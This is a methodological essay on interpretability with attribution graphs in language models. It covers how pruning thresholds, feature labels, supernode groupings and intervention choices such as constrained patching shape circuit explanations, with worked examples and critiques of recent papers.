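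How the software breaks ties is another hidden choice. At a threshold of 0.95, the pseudocode's rule keeps either D or E, depending on how the software sorts equal values. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that tie-breaking can affect a conclusion. They compared the attention heads that a top-ten rule selected in two versions of a model. The versions appeared to share most of these heads when the software always broke ties the same way, but far fewer when it broke them at random. They used a different extraction method, but any ranking with a cut-off can have this problem.

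The same threshold can also leave fewer nodes in one graph than in another. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the 80 and 98 per cent settings to an image generator that processes image and text in separate streams. The pruned graphs had a median of 310 nodes for image targets and 493 for text targets. In the image stream, a few features held most of the influence, so a smaller share of the features was enough to reach 80 per cent.

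### How much a graph loses

Ameisen and colleagues say that their thresholds are arbitrary. They picked the values by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. They also published graphs of one prompt at four node thresholds. The prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", names another fictional organisation, and the model completes it with "SG".

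| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning from 236 nodes to 137 loses little. After that, the loss per node removed rises steadily, and the figures show no natural stopping point at 0.8. A researcher could defend 0.9 just as well, but would then have two and a half times as many nodes to interpret.

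The completeness score averages the non-error share of each node's input, weighting each node by its influence on the output. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact formula, in which the output has a weight of 1. For a pruned graph, the removed nodes count as errors.

In the made-up graph at a threshold of 0.7, the output gets 0.6 of its input from surviving nodes and A gets all of its input from them, so completeness is (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1) / 1.6 = 0.75. This is higher than the default acronym graph's 0.70, even though the made-up graph has lost an entire path. The missing 30 per cent in the acronym graph may well consist of many small contributions that don't form a mechanism, but a missing second mechanism could produce the same score.

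At a threshold of 0.85, the made-up graph's completeness rises only to 0.80, because B is back but has no inputs. The replacement score, which counts only unbroken paths from the prompt to the output, is 0.6 at both thresholds. The two scores can also be far apart in real graphs. Zhuo and colleagues scored unpruned graphs for 100 prompts on Qwen3-8B, using four CLT designs. Average completeness was 0.89 to 0.90, but the average replacement score was only 0.58 to 0.62. Around 40 per cent of the influence on the output therefore began at error nodes even before pruning.

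Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that lets users set both thresholds. The example in their paper uses 0.95 for edges, not 0.98. The library's documentation also lists a default maximum of 7,500 feature nodes. On a long prompt, this cap can exclude features before the pruning threshold applies.

### What no threshold can restore

Raising the threshold brings back what pruning removed, but some parts of a mechanism were never in the graph.

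The method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph has no edges for effects that work by changing them. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which was active on the correct option. It leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model identified 1945 as correct. Searching by hand, the researchers found three features that are active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features matter. How they direct attention to the right option is still largely conjecture. The researchers found many prompts of this kind and call their graphs "essentially useless" for them. Hanna and colleagues point to later work that adds sparse autoencoders to cover attention, so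 this limit of the standard graph may not be permanent.

The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity is important. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, an analyst has to know why these features are off. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing Jordan with an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking for features that were active for either name. This method works well if the analyst already has a suitable comparison in mind.

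Error nodes appear in the graph, but they have no incoming edges. In one example, a user asked for malware in a sentence with scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. A higher threshold would only have added more error nodes.

The completeness score accounts for only one of these gaps, the error nodes. The multiple-choice graph could score highly and still leave out the most important part of the computation, because the score covers only the inputs that the graph represents.

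### The diagram in the paper

Readers usually see a diagram of perhaps a dozen boxes rather than the pruned graph itself. The analyst draws it by selecting nodes from the graph and merging them into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues intentionally do not measure whether these diagrams are sufficient (whether the parts shown could produce the behaviour alone), because a diagram often leaves out parts that are necessary but boring. For example, a diagram of how a model adds two numbers may omit the features for "this is a math problem", without which the model might not add at all.

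That is a fair reason. A diagram without those features would probably fail a sufficiency test, and the failure would be weak evidence against its account of the addition. But readers can't tell whether the omitted features were boring or inconvenient. The diagram would look the same if the analyst had also left out a second path to the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing a family of similar prompts and setting aside the features that all of them share. This would at least replace the analyst's judgment of which features are uninteresting with a rule. Analysts could then test the diagram together with the declared shared features, and treat any other missing feature as a real omission.

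### When a pruned circuit works for the wrong reason

Passing a sufficiency test isn't conclusive either. In the usual test, a researcher runs the model with everything outside the circuit set to zero or to its average value. The circuit passes if the model still gives the right answer.

Suppose four nodes contribute +5, +4, −4 and −3 to the right answer's lead over a wrong one. The lead is +2, so the model answers correctly. A circuit with only the first and last nodes matches this lead exactly, but only because the omitted +4 and −4 cancel out. The +4 node is still essential, since removing it alone from the model changes the lead to −2 and produces the wrong answer.

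With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search for the smallest circuit that gives the right answer has many chances to find such combinations. This hardly matters if the goal is a network that takes less compute to run. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) distinguishes compression, which aims for a small model that performs well, from circuit discovery, which aims to find the mechanism.

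A larger circuit can also do worse than a smaller one. In the four-node example, the +5 node alone gives the right answer. Adding −4 and −3 makes it wrong, and adding +4 makes it right again. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports this pattern in real models with a different kind of dependency graph. Keeping only the pruned graph preserved the model's prediction between 0 and 77 per cent of the time, and in three of four models the rate did not rise steadily as the graph grew. For Llama-3.2-1B it was 12, 12, 0 and 38 per cent at successive sizes. Cancellation would explain this, but it might also happen because removing most of a network puts the rest into states it never normally reaches. The opposite test, removing the graph and checking whether the prediction changes, gave almost the same result for a tenth of the full graph as for all of it, so that test alone would not have revealed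 the problem.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use a stricter standard. They split a small language model's weights into components and require that the model still work when they remove any combination of the unneeded ones, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. The two-node circuit fails this test if one removes the +4 node but keeps the −4 node. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues developed the standard for training their components, but an analyst could apply the same idea to the nodes missing from an attribution graph. The search for damaging combinations would need limits, because without them it could probably break a correct circuit by adding up many tiny effects.

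Attribution graphs are less exposed to this problem than circuits found by searching for the right output. Their pruning algorithm never checks whether the remaining nodes reproduce the answer, and it ranks by absolute value, so +4 and −4 both rank above −3. The problem returns if the analyst tries several hand-picked subgraphs and publishes the one that happens to work.

### What to report

An account of a circuit should come with its node and edge thresholds, the rule for the last node, any cap on the number of features, and the output the analyst traced. Most of this fits in a sentence. Repeating the pruning at several thresholds is more informative, and it adds little computation because the computationally intensive attribution step runs only once. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measured an overhead of 5.5 per cent for pruning one graph under many settings and combining the results.

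Parekh sorts edges into those that survive every threshold setting, those that survive at least half, and the rest, which he labels noise. That label is too harsh, since an edge that appears only at loose thresholds may be weak but real. Parekh also varies the node and edge thresholds in opposite directions, which is useful. If both only became looser, each graph would contain the previous one, and the edges that survive every setting would be those of the strictest graph. Sorting edges this way doesn't measure how much such choices change a whole analysis.

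The analyst can give the threshold at which each node in an explanation enters the graph. They should also list the most influential nodes missing from the diagram, separating those the algorithm pruned from those they left out by hand. For each threshold, they should report the completeness and replacement scores and note whether attention or inactive features might carry the important step.

For the made-up graph, such a report could read: "A and C are present at 0.7. B appears at 0.8 and supplies 40 per cent of the output's input. We left it out of the diagram and have not tested it." A reader would then know that there is an alternative to the one-path explanation, and which node to intervene on to test it.

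## Labelling features and grouping them

The nodes that remain after pruning are identified only by a layer, a token position and an index number, so the analyst gives them meaning by naming the features and deciding which belong together. Most of the words in an explanation of a circuit come from this step. For example, a diagram shows "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin" because the analyst looked at a set of features and called them "Texas".

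### How a feature gets its name

Ameisen and colleagues mostly label features by hand, using the tokens each feature promotes and snippets of text that activate it, including some that activate it only weakly. They sometimes start from a label written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

Features near the network's input and output are the easiest to name, since many early features respond to one word and many late features promote one word. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, so researchers may also look at which other features they connect to in the graph.

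Using a feature's connections to label it can make the reasoning circular. Suppose a middle-layer feature is active on American addresses, many of them in Texas. On a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it receives input from a "Dallas" feature and sends output to a "say Austin" feature. From the snippets alone, "American addresses" would be a fair label. Given its neighbours, "Texas" looks better, because Texas links Dallas to Austin. An analyst who picks "Texas" has chosen the label because it completes the path, so the path "Dallas, Texas, Austin" is not independent evidence that the model reasons in two steps.

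A feature's connections are evidence about what it does, but it is a mistake to use them both to choose its label and to support the path through it. An analyst can avoid this by labelling features before seeing the graph, then recording which labels changed afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before running interventions, but this solves a different problem, because the analyst has already seen the graph by then.

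### Labels that turned out wrong

Addition is one of the few tasks where researchers can check a label against every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. Some labels based on the snippets were wrong. Because of what came next in the text, they had taken one feature for "the sum ends in 5", but it was in fact active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9.

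A "6 + 9" feature is easy to mislabel as "sum ends in 5" because 6 + 9 does end in 5. But a feature for sums ending in 5 should also be active on 7 + 8 and 2 + 3. The "6 + 9" feature is more like one entry in a lookup table, and it feeds a separate feature for the last digit of the sum. The wrong label hides this intermediate step. Suppressing the feature might not expose the error, since that should disturb the last digit of 36 + 59 under both labels.

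The researchers also struggled to tell apart features for rough magnitudes at different scales. Some features seemed to respond only to certain inputs because those inputs were common in the snippets. They suggest such errors are worse among dozens of subtly different refusal features. Nobody can list every possible refusal the way one can list 10,000 sums, so most labels never get this kind of check.

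A label can also correctly describe what a feature promotes but not when it is active. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". Each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became less general as the transcoder grew. A reader who sees "say 'during'" in a diagram will expect the same feature the next time the model says "during", and will often be wrong.

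### What goes into a supernode

If no single feature means "say 'during'", an analyst who needs that concept has to assemble it from several. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar connections in the graph. They choose among these criteria based on "the facet which is important for the claim" they are making about the mechanism.

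Grouping features this way makes sense for explaining a mechanism but is awkward for testing one, because the claim helps determine the groups, which then appear in the diagram that supports the claim. Ameisen and colleagues call the process "inherently somewhat subjective". They don't measure how coherent their groups are, and leave readers to judge.

The rules for grouping features into supernodes are loose. Features in a supernode should generally promote each other, and their effects on later nodes should have the same sign, but these rules leave much to the analyst's judgment. For example, the "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. It was kept because its response to Jordan is what matters on that prompt, but another analyst could reasonably have left it out.

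Once the groups exist, a formula gives the strength of the edge from a source supernode S to a target supernode T:

edge(S→T) = Σ [e(t) × Σ A′(s→t)] / Σ e(t)

The inner sum runs over the features *s* in S, and the outer sums over the features *t* in T. The term e(t), which Ameisen and colleagues write as "frac_external", is the fraction of *t*'s input that comes from outside its own supernode. A′ holds the edge weights as shares of each target's input. The formula averages the share of input that the target group's features get from the source group, giving less weight to features that get most of their input from inside their own group.

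### Four features, two diagrams

In a made-up example, a model completes "The currency used in Paris is the" with "euro", and the pruned graph has four features. P is active on the word "Paris". X is active on texts about French life, most of them set in Paris. F is active on texts about the French state and its economy. E promotes the word "euro".

| Target | Input from P | Input from X | Input from F |
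|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | – | – |
| F | 20% | 80% | – |
| E | 20% | 70% | 10% |

Feature X could go with F in a supernode called "France" or with P in one called "Paris". Both groupings follow the loose rules, because P promotes X, X promotes F, and every effect is positive.

If X is grouped with F, the edge from "Paris" to "France" averages over two features. X gets all its input from outside the group, so e(X) = 1, and F gets 20 per cent, so e(F) = 0.2. The edge is (1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 1.2 = 0.87. The other edges follow from the table.

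| Edge | X in "France" | X in "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris → France | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| France → say "euro" | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Paris → say "euro" | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The same underlying graph can suggest different mechanisms depending on how a researcher groups its features. If the researcher puts feature X in the "France" group, the model appears to identify the country and then recall its currency. If X goes in the "Paris" group, the model appears to associate the city directly with the euro, with the country playing little part.

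Intervening on the whole group may not settle whether X belongs in it. Suppressing "France" in the first diagram should make "euro" much less likely, as the two-step story predicts, but most of that drop would come from X. Asking the model about the currency used in Lyon would be more useful, because X should be active there too if it stands for France.

### Probe prompting

An experienced researcher can take an hour or two to annotate one graph by hand, which is the main reason people want to automate the task. Automation might also remove some of the analyst's freedom, and three recent methods show how much.

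Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, replace reading snippets with a small experiment. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five probes, which are new prompts with similar wording but different content. A program then measures each feature's activation on every token of the probes. On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is". Across the probes it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before the word "capital", so the program named it "say capital".

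Fixed rules turn these measurements into labels. A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80 per cent of the probes, and on no other word, counts as a detector for that word. A feature that peaks on words like "is" can count as a "say X" feature, but only from layer 7 onwards. The program then merges features with the same role and name into a supernode.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed one state's supernodes in Gemma-2-2B, amplified another's, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital. It did so for 72.8 per cent of 2,450 pairs of states. Steering random features, matched for number and layer, worked for 0.7 per cent, and steering the most influential features in the graph worked for 4.2 per cent. The 72.8 per cent figure counts the best result for each pair over several combinations of supernodes and several steering strengths. Always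 using all three kinds of supernode at one default strength gave only 31.5 per cent. But the random features also had several attempts and a search over strengths, so the search can't explain the gap between the supernodes and the random features.

The method was developed mainly on state capitals, and Birardi and Paulo then applied it unchanged to other subjects. It succeeded for 77.8 per cent of pairs when the model had to name a book's author, 41.7 per cent for a company's founder and 18.9 per cent for a painter's first name. Random features succeeded less often in each case.

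Much of the analyst's freedom now lies in choosing the cut-offs. Birardi and Paulo adjusted these on pilot graphs and did not measure how other values would change the results. Some cut-offs also determine part of the result in advance. The layer-7 rule prevents the program from finding a "say X" feature in the first few layers, so its output is not evidence that such features appear only later. The labels for content words and "say X" features also come from the probes, which a language model wrote after seeing the prompt and sometimes the answer. Still, anyone can inspect the rules, and keeping them fixed prevents an analyst from adjusting them to get a better result on a particular prompt.

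### ADAG

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group features by what they do in the graph. Their method gives each feature a profile that records how much each prompt token contributes to the feature's activation and how much the feature contributes to each candidate output. They tested the method on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta.

They argue that snippets and promoted tokens describe a feature too locally. In their tests, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, text further back explained more of the activation.

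Two features belong together if both parts of their profiles are similar. ADAG combines the two similarities, a and c, with a harmonic mean, 2ac / (a + c), which is low whenever either is low. If two features have an input similarity of 0.9 but an output similarity of 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. This separates features that respond to the same words but push the output in different directions. A standard clustering algorithm then divides the features into groups. The researchers chose the number of groups by hand, using 64 for the state-capital prompts and 20 for a set of prompts about medication.

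The choice of how many groups to use matters because no number is obvious from the data. Arora and colleagues report silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are high when features are much closer to their own group than to any other. Their method scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, so the groups overlap heavily at both settings. A variant scored 0.27 with 64 groups, but its groups were far less even in size and more often mixed features with opposite effects. Arora and colleagues preferred balanced groups and acknowledge that it is unclear in advance what makes a good supernode.

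One language model then proposes descriptions of each group, and another uses each description to predict the group's profile. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with one human expert's for eight groups that people had made for the Dallas prompt. On the input side, the model and the expert scored about the same, at 0.774 and 0.779. On the output side, the model scored clearly higher, at 0.812 against 0.648. The model had an advantage, though, because its score came from the best of 20 attempts.

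A group can have a strong effect and still have a poor label. In the medication experiment, Llama sometimes gave dangerous advice, and switching off one group of neurons stopped this completely. Arora and colleagues label this group "urgent medication reminders" in the results table and "medical pronouns" in the text, but suspect that it handles following instructions in general. The intervention shows that the group contributes to the dangerous advice, but it doesn't support any of these three descriptions over the others.

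### Asking a language model to group the features

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use the simplest procedure of the three. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature from five snippets and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The same model then groups the descriptions, starting with the 50 most influential features, adding the rest in batches, and finally merging, renaming or dropping groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

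They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a model read a description of a supernode and had to pick out its one member from ten feature descriptions. It was right 66.6 per cent of the time for the human groups and 80.8 per cent for automated groups of roughly similar size. In another test, it had to pick out the five of ten text snippets that belonged to the group, and it scored 81.8 per cent for the human groups and 81.7 per cent for the automated ones.

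The first test favours the automated groups. GPT-5 mini formed them from feature descriptions, which the test also uses, whereas people may have grouped features by their connections in the graph. In addition, the wrong options were features the annotator had left ungrouped. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so some of these options may well have fitted. The near-tie on text snippets is probably the fairer comparison.

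A bigger problem is that a group of features can be coherent and still reveal nothing about how the model does arithmetic. Patel and colleagues annotated about 200 addition prompts and got 1,885 supernodes, of which only 12 had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the names referred to a digit or symbol in the prompt, or to the model being about to produce a number. On a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87 per cent on the feature test and 70 per cent on the snippet test. Patel and colleagues conclude that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it explains how the model adds.

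On 100 questions about capitals, the method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country 97 times. This is weaker support for the two-step story than it sounds, because GPT-5 mini was given the question and the model's top three predictions, and could presumably have filled in the intermediate step, such as Texas for Dallas, without using the features. It was, however, instructed to take names from the feature descriptions. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so GPT-5 mini did not simply invent them.

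The analyst's preferences are now in the instructions, which call for "a cohesive attribution graph" and direct the model to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted output. Following them could remove evidence that a language model reached its answer in a strange way. Surprising groups can remain, however. In a search of 1,000 Wikipedia prompts, Patel and colleagues found one about a highway that "begins to follow the North". Gemma continued it with "Fork", and its full continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". The annotated graph had several groups about rivers, although the prompt never mentions water.

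### Do annotators agree?

If two analysts annotated the same graph independently, their agreement would show how much the diagram depends on who drew it. The three evaluations do not measure this agreement, because they compare a program with one expert or with one set of human annotations.

Those comparisons do show that groupings can differ widely. For the analogy "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", Patel and colleagues' program made separate groups for countries, nationalities and languages, while the human annotators used broader ones. For a French prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the program added a "say football" group, which competes with the right answer and is missing from the human diagram.

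The largest difference is on the Dallas prompt. Birardi and Paulo's program put 458 features into eight supernodes, while the human annotation has 21 features in five. Yet in a test that tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about the other 49 states, the program's groups for Texas succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38. The program supplied the groups for the other state in both cases, because people had annotated only the Dallas graph. Passing this test is therefore little evidence of which grouping is better.

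Anyone who measures agreement should also choose the statistic carefully, because a high percentage can easily hide a disagreement about the one feature on which the explanation depends. In the Paris example, the four features form six pairs. The two groupings agree on four of these pairs, or 67 per cent, but all four are pairs that both groupings keep apart. The adjusted Rand index, which is zero when agreement is no better than chance, is −0.2.

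### Can a subjective grouping be tested?

Some researchers see a deeper problem, which is that you must define two things before you can say that one causes the other, and causal methods can't supply the definitions. Epidemiologists face this problem when they ask whether obesity causes death. The answer may depend on whether people lose weight through diet, surgery or illness, so the question is incomplete until someone specifies the change. Likewise, "Does the Texas supernode cause the answer 'Austin'?" is incomplete until someone lists the supernode's features and specifies how to change them. Each list gives a different question, and the data don't determine which one to ask.

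On this view, automation can't remove the subjectivity, because someone still has to choose the probes, the similarity measure or the instructions. The only way to validate those choices is for a person to look at examples and judge whether the names fit the groups. Researchers should therefore publish how they labelled their features, including the examples they checked, so that others can disagree with specific decisions.

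The methods above support most of this argument. All three moved the analyst's judgement to another step, and none produced a grouping that the data forced on the analyst. But that doesn't make all groupings equally good. Once an analyst has listed the features in "Texas" and predicted what should happen when they change, the analyst no longer controls the result. In the test with 49 states, two very different groupings succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, while random features never did.

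Reasonable groupings can also fail. In one of Birardi and Paulo's experiments, the model had to name the founder of the company that makes Windows. They suppressed the "company" features for Windows and amplified those for Oculus, which makes virtual-reality headsets. If the label was right, the model should have answered "Palmer", for the founder Palmer Luckey. Instead, its top candidate was "Rift", the name of the headset. They suggest that the "company" features represent the product rather than the company.

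The new label may be correct, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the result, so it needs to be tested on a company they did not use to come up with it.

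## Testing a circuit story with interventions

The earlier steps all deal with the replacement model. Interventions test the original model, so they are the first step that can show a circuit story is wrong. How likely they are to do so depends on what the analyst measures, because the usual method almost guarantees that some predictions come true.

### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues call their standard method constrained patching. Suppose an analyst wants to test feature A, which reads at layer 1 and writes to layers 1, 2 and 3.

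1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record A's activation, the output of each MLP layer and the attention patterns.
2. Choose a steering factor and a range of layers to patch, here layers 1 to 3.
3. In each recorded MLP output within the range, multiply A's contribution by the steering factor.
4. Run the model again, holding the MLP outputs in the range at these edited values and the attention patterns at their recorded ones. The MLP layers after the range compute their outputs as usual.
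5. Measure the later features and the output.

If A's activation is *a* and the steering factor is M, the patch has the same effect as changing A's activation by (M − 1) × a. A factor of 0 removes A, a factor of −1 makes a change twice as large as removal, and a factor of −5 makes a change six times as large. Features never have negative activations without intervention, so both negative factors put the model into a state that A could not produce.

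Holding the outputs fixed prevents double counting. In the original model, layer 3's output may depend partly on layer 2's. If the analyst changed layer 2, let layer 3 respond, and then also added A's change to layer 3, they would count the same effect twice.

The drawback of constrained patching is that the MLP layers inside the range can't react to the patch. Iterative patching recomputes the features in the range as the change spreads. It captures more of the effect, but it relies on the replacement model inside the range, and errors can build up because the method repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph's edges, but Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the default in the *circuit-tracer* library, with constrained patching and a version for direct effects as options. Two analysts who both report reversing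 the "Texas" features may therefore have run different experiments.

### Direct effects come almost free

Suppose an analyst's story is that A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the output token X. The analyst reverses A and finds that B switches off. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", so this result is only weak support for the story.

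The experiment is nearly guaranteed to agree with the graph because both do almost the same calculation. To draw the edge from A to B, the software multiplies A's output by the fixed weights B uses to read it. To measure B after the intervention, the analyst applies the same weights to the altered activations. With attention frozen, this repeats the multiplication with a different value for A. Agreement is guaranteed if the patch extends to the layer where B reads. If the patch stops earlier, the layers in between can respond to the change, so the results may differ.

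B is also a transcoder feature, so a reading of zero doesn't show that anything has switched off in the original model. The original MLP layer may still be writing what B is supposed to write. If it has stopped, C should change too. An intervention tests for such changes further along the path, which are called knock-on effects.

When an analyst reverses A to test a path through B to C, part of the change in C may come from A's direct edge to C. In a made-up example, C has a total input of 8, of which 5 comes from B, 2 comes directly from A, and 1 comes from elsewhere. Reversing A changes its direct contribution from 2 to −2, so C's input falls to 4 even if B's contribution stays the same. If B's contribution disappears as well, the input falls to −1 and C switches off. An analyst who sees C drop by half might report that the result supports the path through B, although the direct edge alone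 would produce that drop. The analyst should first work out how much of the predicted drop the direct edge explains, and then test whether the rest occurs.

The same applies to the output. If A has a direct edge to X, then X will usually become less likely even if the rest of the story is wrong.

### Choices inside the test

The range of patched layers partly determines whether the test can detect knock-on effects. Suppose B reads at layer 4. If the analyst patches layers 1 to 5, layer 4's output stays at its recorded value even if B now reads as zero, so the patch overwrites the effect the analyst wanted to measure. A range that is too short, however, leaves some of A's own writes unchanged.

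No single range is right for every feature, so it is reasonable to try several. Ameisen and colleagues typically do so and use the one with the largest effect. But how the effect changes across ranges is a better test than its maximum. In the acronym prompt, the "Analytics" features mostly act through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and beyond. The researchers therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the patch extended over these later features. If "Analytics" simply promoted "DAG" directly, there would be no reason to expect the effect to shrink there.

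Researchers can choose the steering factor just as freely. In the acronym experiments, a factor of −1 on either "say _A" or "say DA_" had only a minor effect on the output, but suppressing "say _A" at −5 did have an effect. When the researchers add a feature that was not active on the prompt, they often set its activation well above its usual level.

The same factor can also cause a much larger disturbance in one group than in another because groups differ in size. The "say _A" supernode has one feature, while "say D_" has six. Changing several features together hides which of them matter, as with the "France" group in the Paris example.

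Freezing attention can change the result of an intervention. In the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, activating the "correct answer" features on option C made the model answer "C". With attention frozen, the same intervention didn't change the answer. An analyst who ran only the frozen version would wrongly conclude that these features are irrelevant. Freezing attention is reasonable when checking an edge, because the graph doesn't model changes in attention, but a claim about what causes the model's answer also needs a test in which attention can change.

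Finally, the analyst must decide what counts as success. Ameisen and colleagues mostly check whether effects go in the predicted direction, which they call a very coarse degree of validation. In the example with A, B and C, a drop to 4 and a drop to −1 would both pass this check, although only the drop to −1 supports the path through B.

### The cost of looking for the best setting

Suppose a story is false, but each layer range has a 10 per cent chance of showing the predicted effect anyway. If an analyst tries ten independent ranges and reports the best one, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Repeating the experiment would not reduce this risk, because the 10 per cent is the share of false stories that would pass at a given range, not measurement noise.

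Real layer ranges are not independent. Layers 1 to 5 and layers 1 to 6 share five layers, and both patches change the same feature, whose writes all enter the same residual stream. If one range gives a false success, its neighbour probably will too. Ten overlapping ranges might be equivalent to only three independent tries. If each try has a 10 per cent chance of a false success, the chance of at least one in three tries is 27 per cent. The equivalent number of tries varies by case, but an analyst can estimate the false-success rate of the whole search by running it on features that have no role in the story.

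Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, searched over a wide range of steering factors. They trained small models on five languages and asked them for the opposite of "men". Some models repeated "men" instead of answering "women", especially in languages other than English. Harrasse and colleagues proposed that two groups of features compete, one leading to "women" and one copying "men" from the prompt. To test this, they searched for the best factors between 1 and 30 for the first group and between −30 and −1 for the second. (These factors scale a fixed vector added to the residual stream, so they are not comparable with the factor of −5 above.) They could make the model give the right answer in every example where it had failed.

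If they tried every pair of whole numbers, they tested 900 settings per example. The bigger problem is that features that promote "women" should make "women" more likely if amplified enough, whatever caused the original mistake. The result therefore shows that the model can produce the right answer when these features are amplified, but not that it failed because the copying group outweighed them.

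The paper's data suggest a harder test. The "women" group was more active on the English prompts, where the models did better, so an analyst could raise its activation on the Arabic prompt to the English level and no further. If weak activation caused the mistake, this should often correct it. If correcting it takes activation far above the English level, something else is probably wrong.

### Reversing the digits in 36 + 59

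The addition prompt "calc: 36+59=" makes risky predictions easier to identify, because the circuit story includes predictions for several parts of the model. Ameisen and colleagues ran the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a steering factor of −1.

In their story, the model works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum in parallel. For the last digit, "_6" and "_9" features activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. For the size, features for numbers around 30 and around 59 lead to features for a sum of about 92. Both paths then feed a feature for sums ending in 95.

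When the researchers reversed "_6", the features along the last-digit path became less active, while the size path stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98. The researchers note that 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as though the model had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, reversing "_9" should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn readers to treat "such numerology" with skepticism.

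The warning is justified. A model choosing at random among the nine numbers in the nineties other than 95 would match this doubling rule at least once in two tries 21 per cent of the time. The graph also gives no clear reason to expect doubling, since reversing "_6" doesn't put a second 9 in its place. Even the 9 in the tens place needs an explanation, because the closest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88, not 98. The researchers suggest that other size features preserve the tens digit, which may be true, but the story can't predict 98 without specifying how the two paths combine.

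The table lists the story's predictions for reversing "_6", roughly from safest to riskiest. The exact-answer row also covers "_9".

| Prediction | Result | How easily could it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| The "_6 + _9" feature becomes less active | Yes | Hardly at all, because this is a direct effect |
| The model stops answering 95 | Yes | Not very easily, because many kinds of damage would do this |
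| The features for sums ending in 5 and 95 become less active | Yes | More easily, if direct edges don't explain the change |
| The size path stays mostly intact | Yes | Quite easily, because general damage would affect it too |
| The answer stays in the nineties | Yes | Quite easily, because the model could give almost any number |
| The doubling rule gives the exact answers, 98 and 92 | 98 and 91 | Very easily, and it did fail once |

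The intact size path is better evidence than the answer 98. Reversing the size features produced the opposite pattern, suppressing the size path and leaving the last-digit path intact. General damage would be unlikely to spare a different path each time, so the two results together support the claim that the paths are separate, even though the researchers can't predict the exact answer.

Two other results are harder to score. When the researchers reversed the "_6 + _9" feature, the model's predictions spread over a range of about 5. When they reversed the feature for sums ending in 95, the predictions spread more widely. Both results seem compatible with the story, but the diagram doesn't make it obvious which reversal should spread the predictions further. An analyst would have to work that out first to count this as a test.

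### Testing graphs in bulk

Analysts usually intervene on the paths they find interesting, so their successes are weak evidence about the rest of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also ran two broader tests that avoid this selection.

In one test, they again removed features one at a time on 20 prompts, as they did when checking the influence ranking used in pruning. This time they patched each feature over the layer where it reads and the next two layers, and measured how much the later features changed relative to their original activations. The Spearman correlation between these changes and each feature's influence on the others according to the graph was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

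This is a good result for the graphs, especially since every feature had the same relative layer range, so the researchers could not pick the best range for each. They say the choice of range was arbitrary. However, the comparison includes pairs of features with direct edges, for which some agreement is nearly guaranteed. It also ignores signs, so an effect in the wrong direction can count as a success if its size is right. A stricter comparison would keep the signs and use only pairs with no direct edge.

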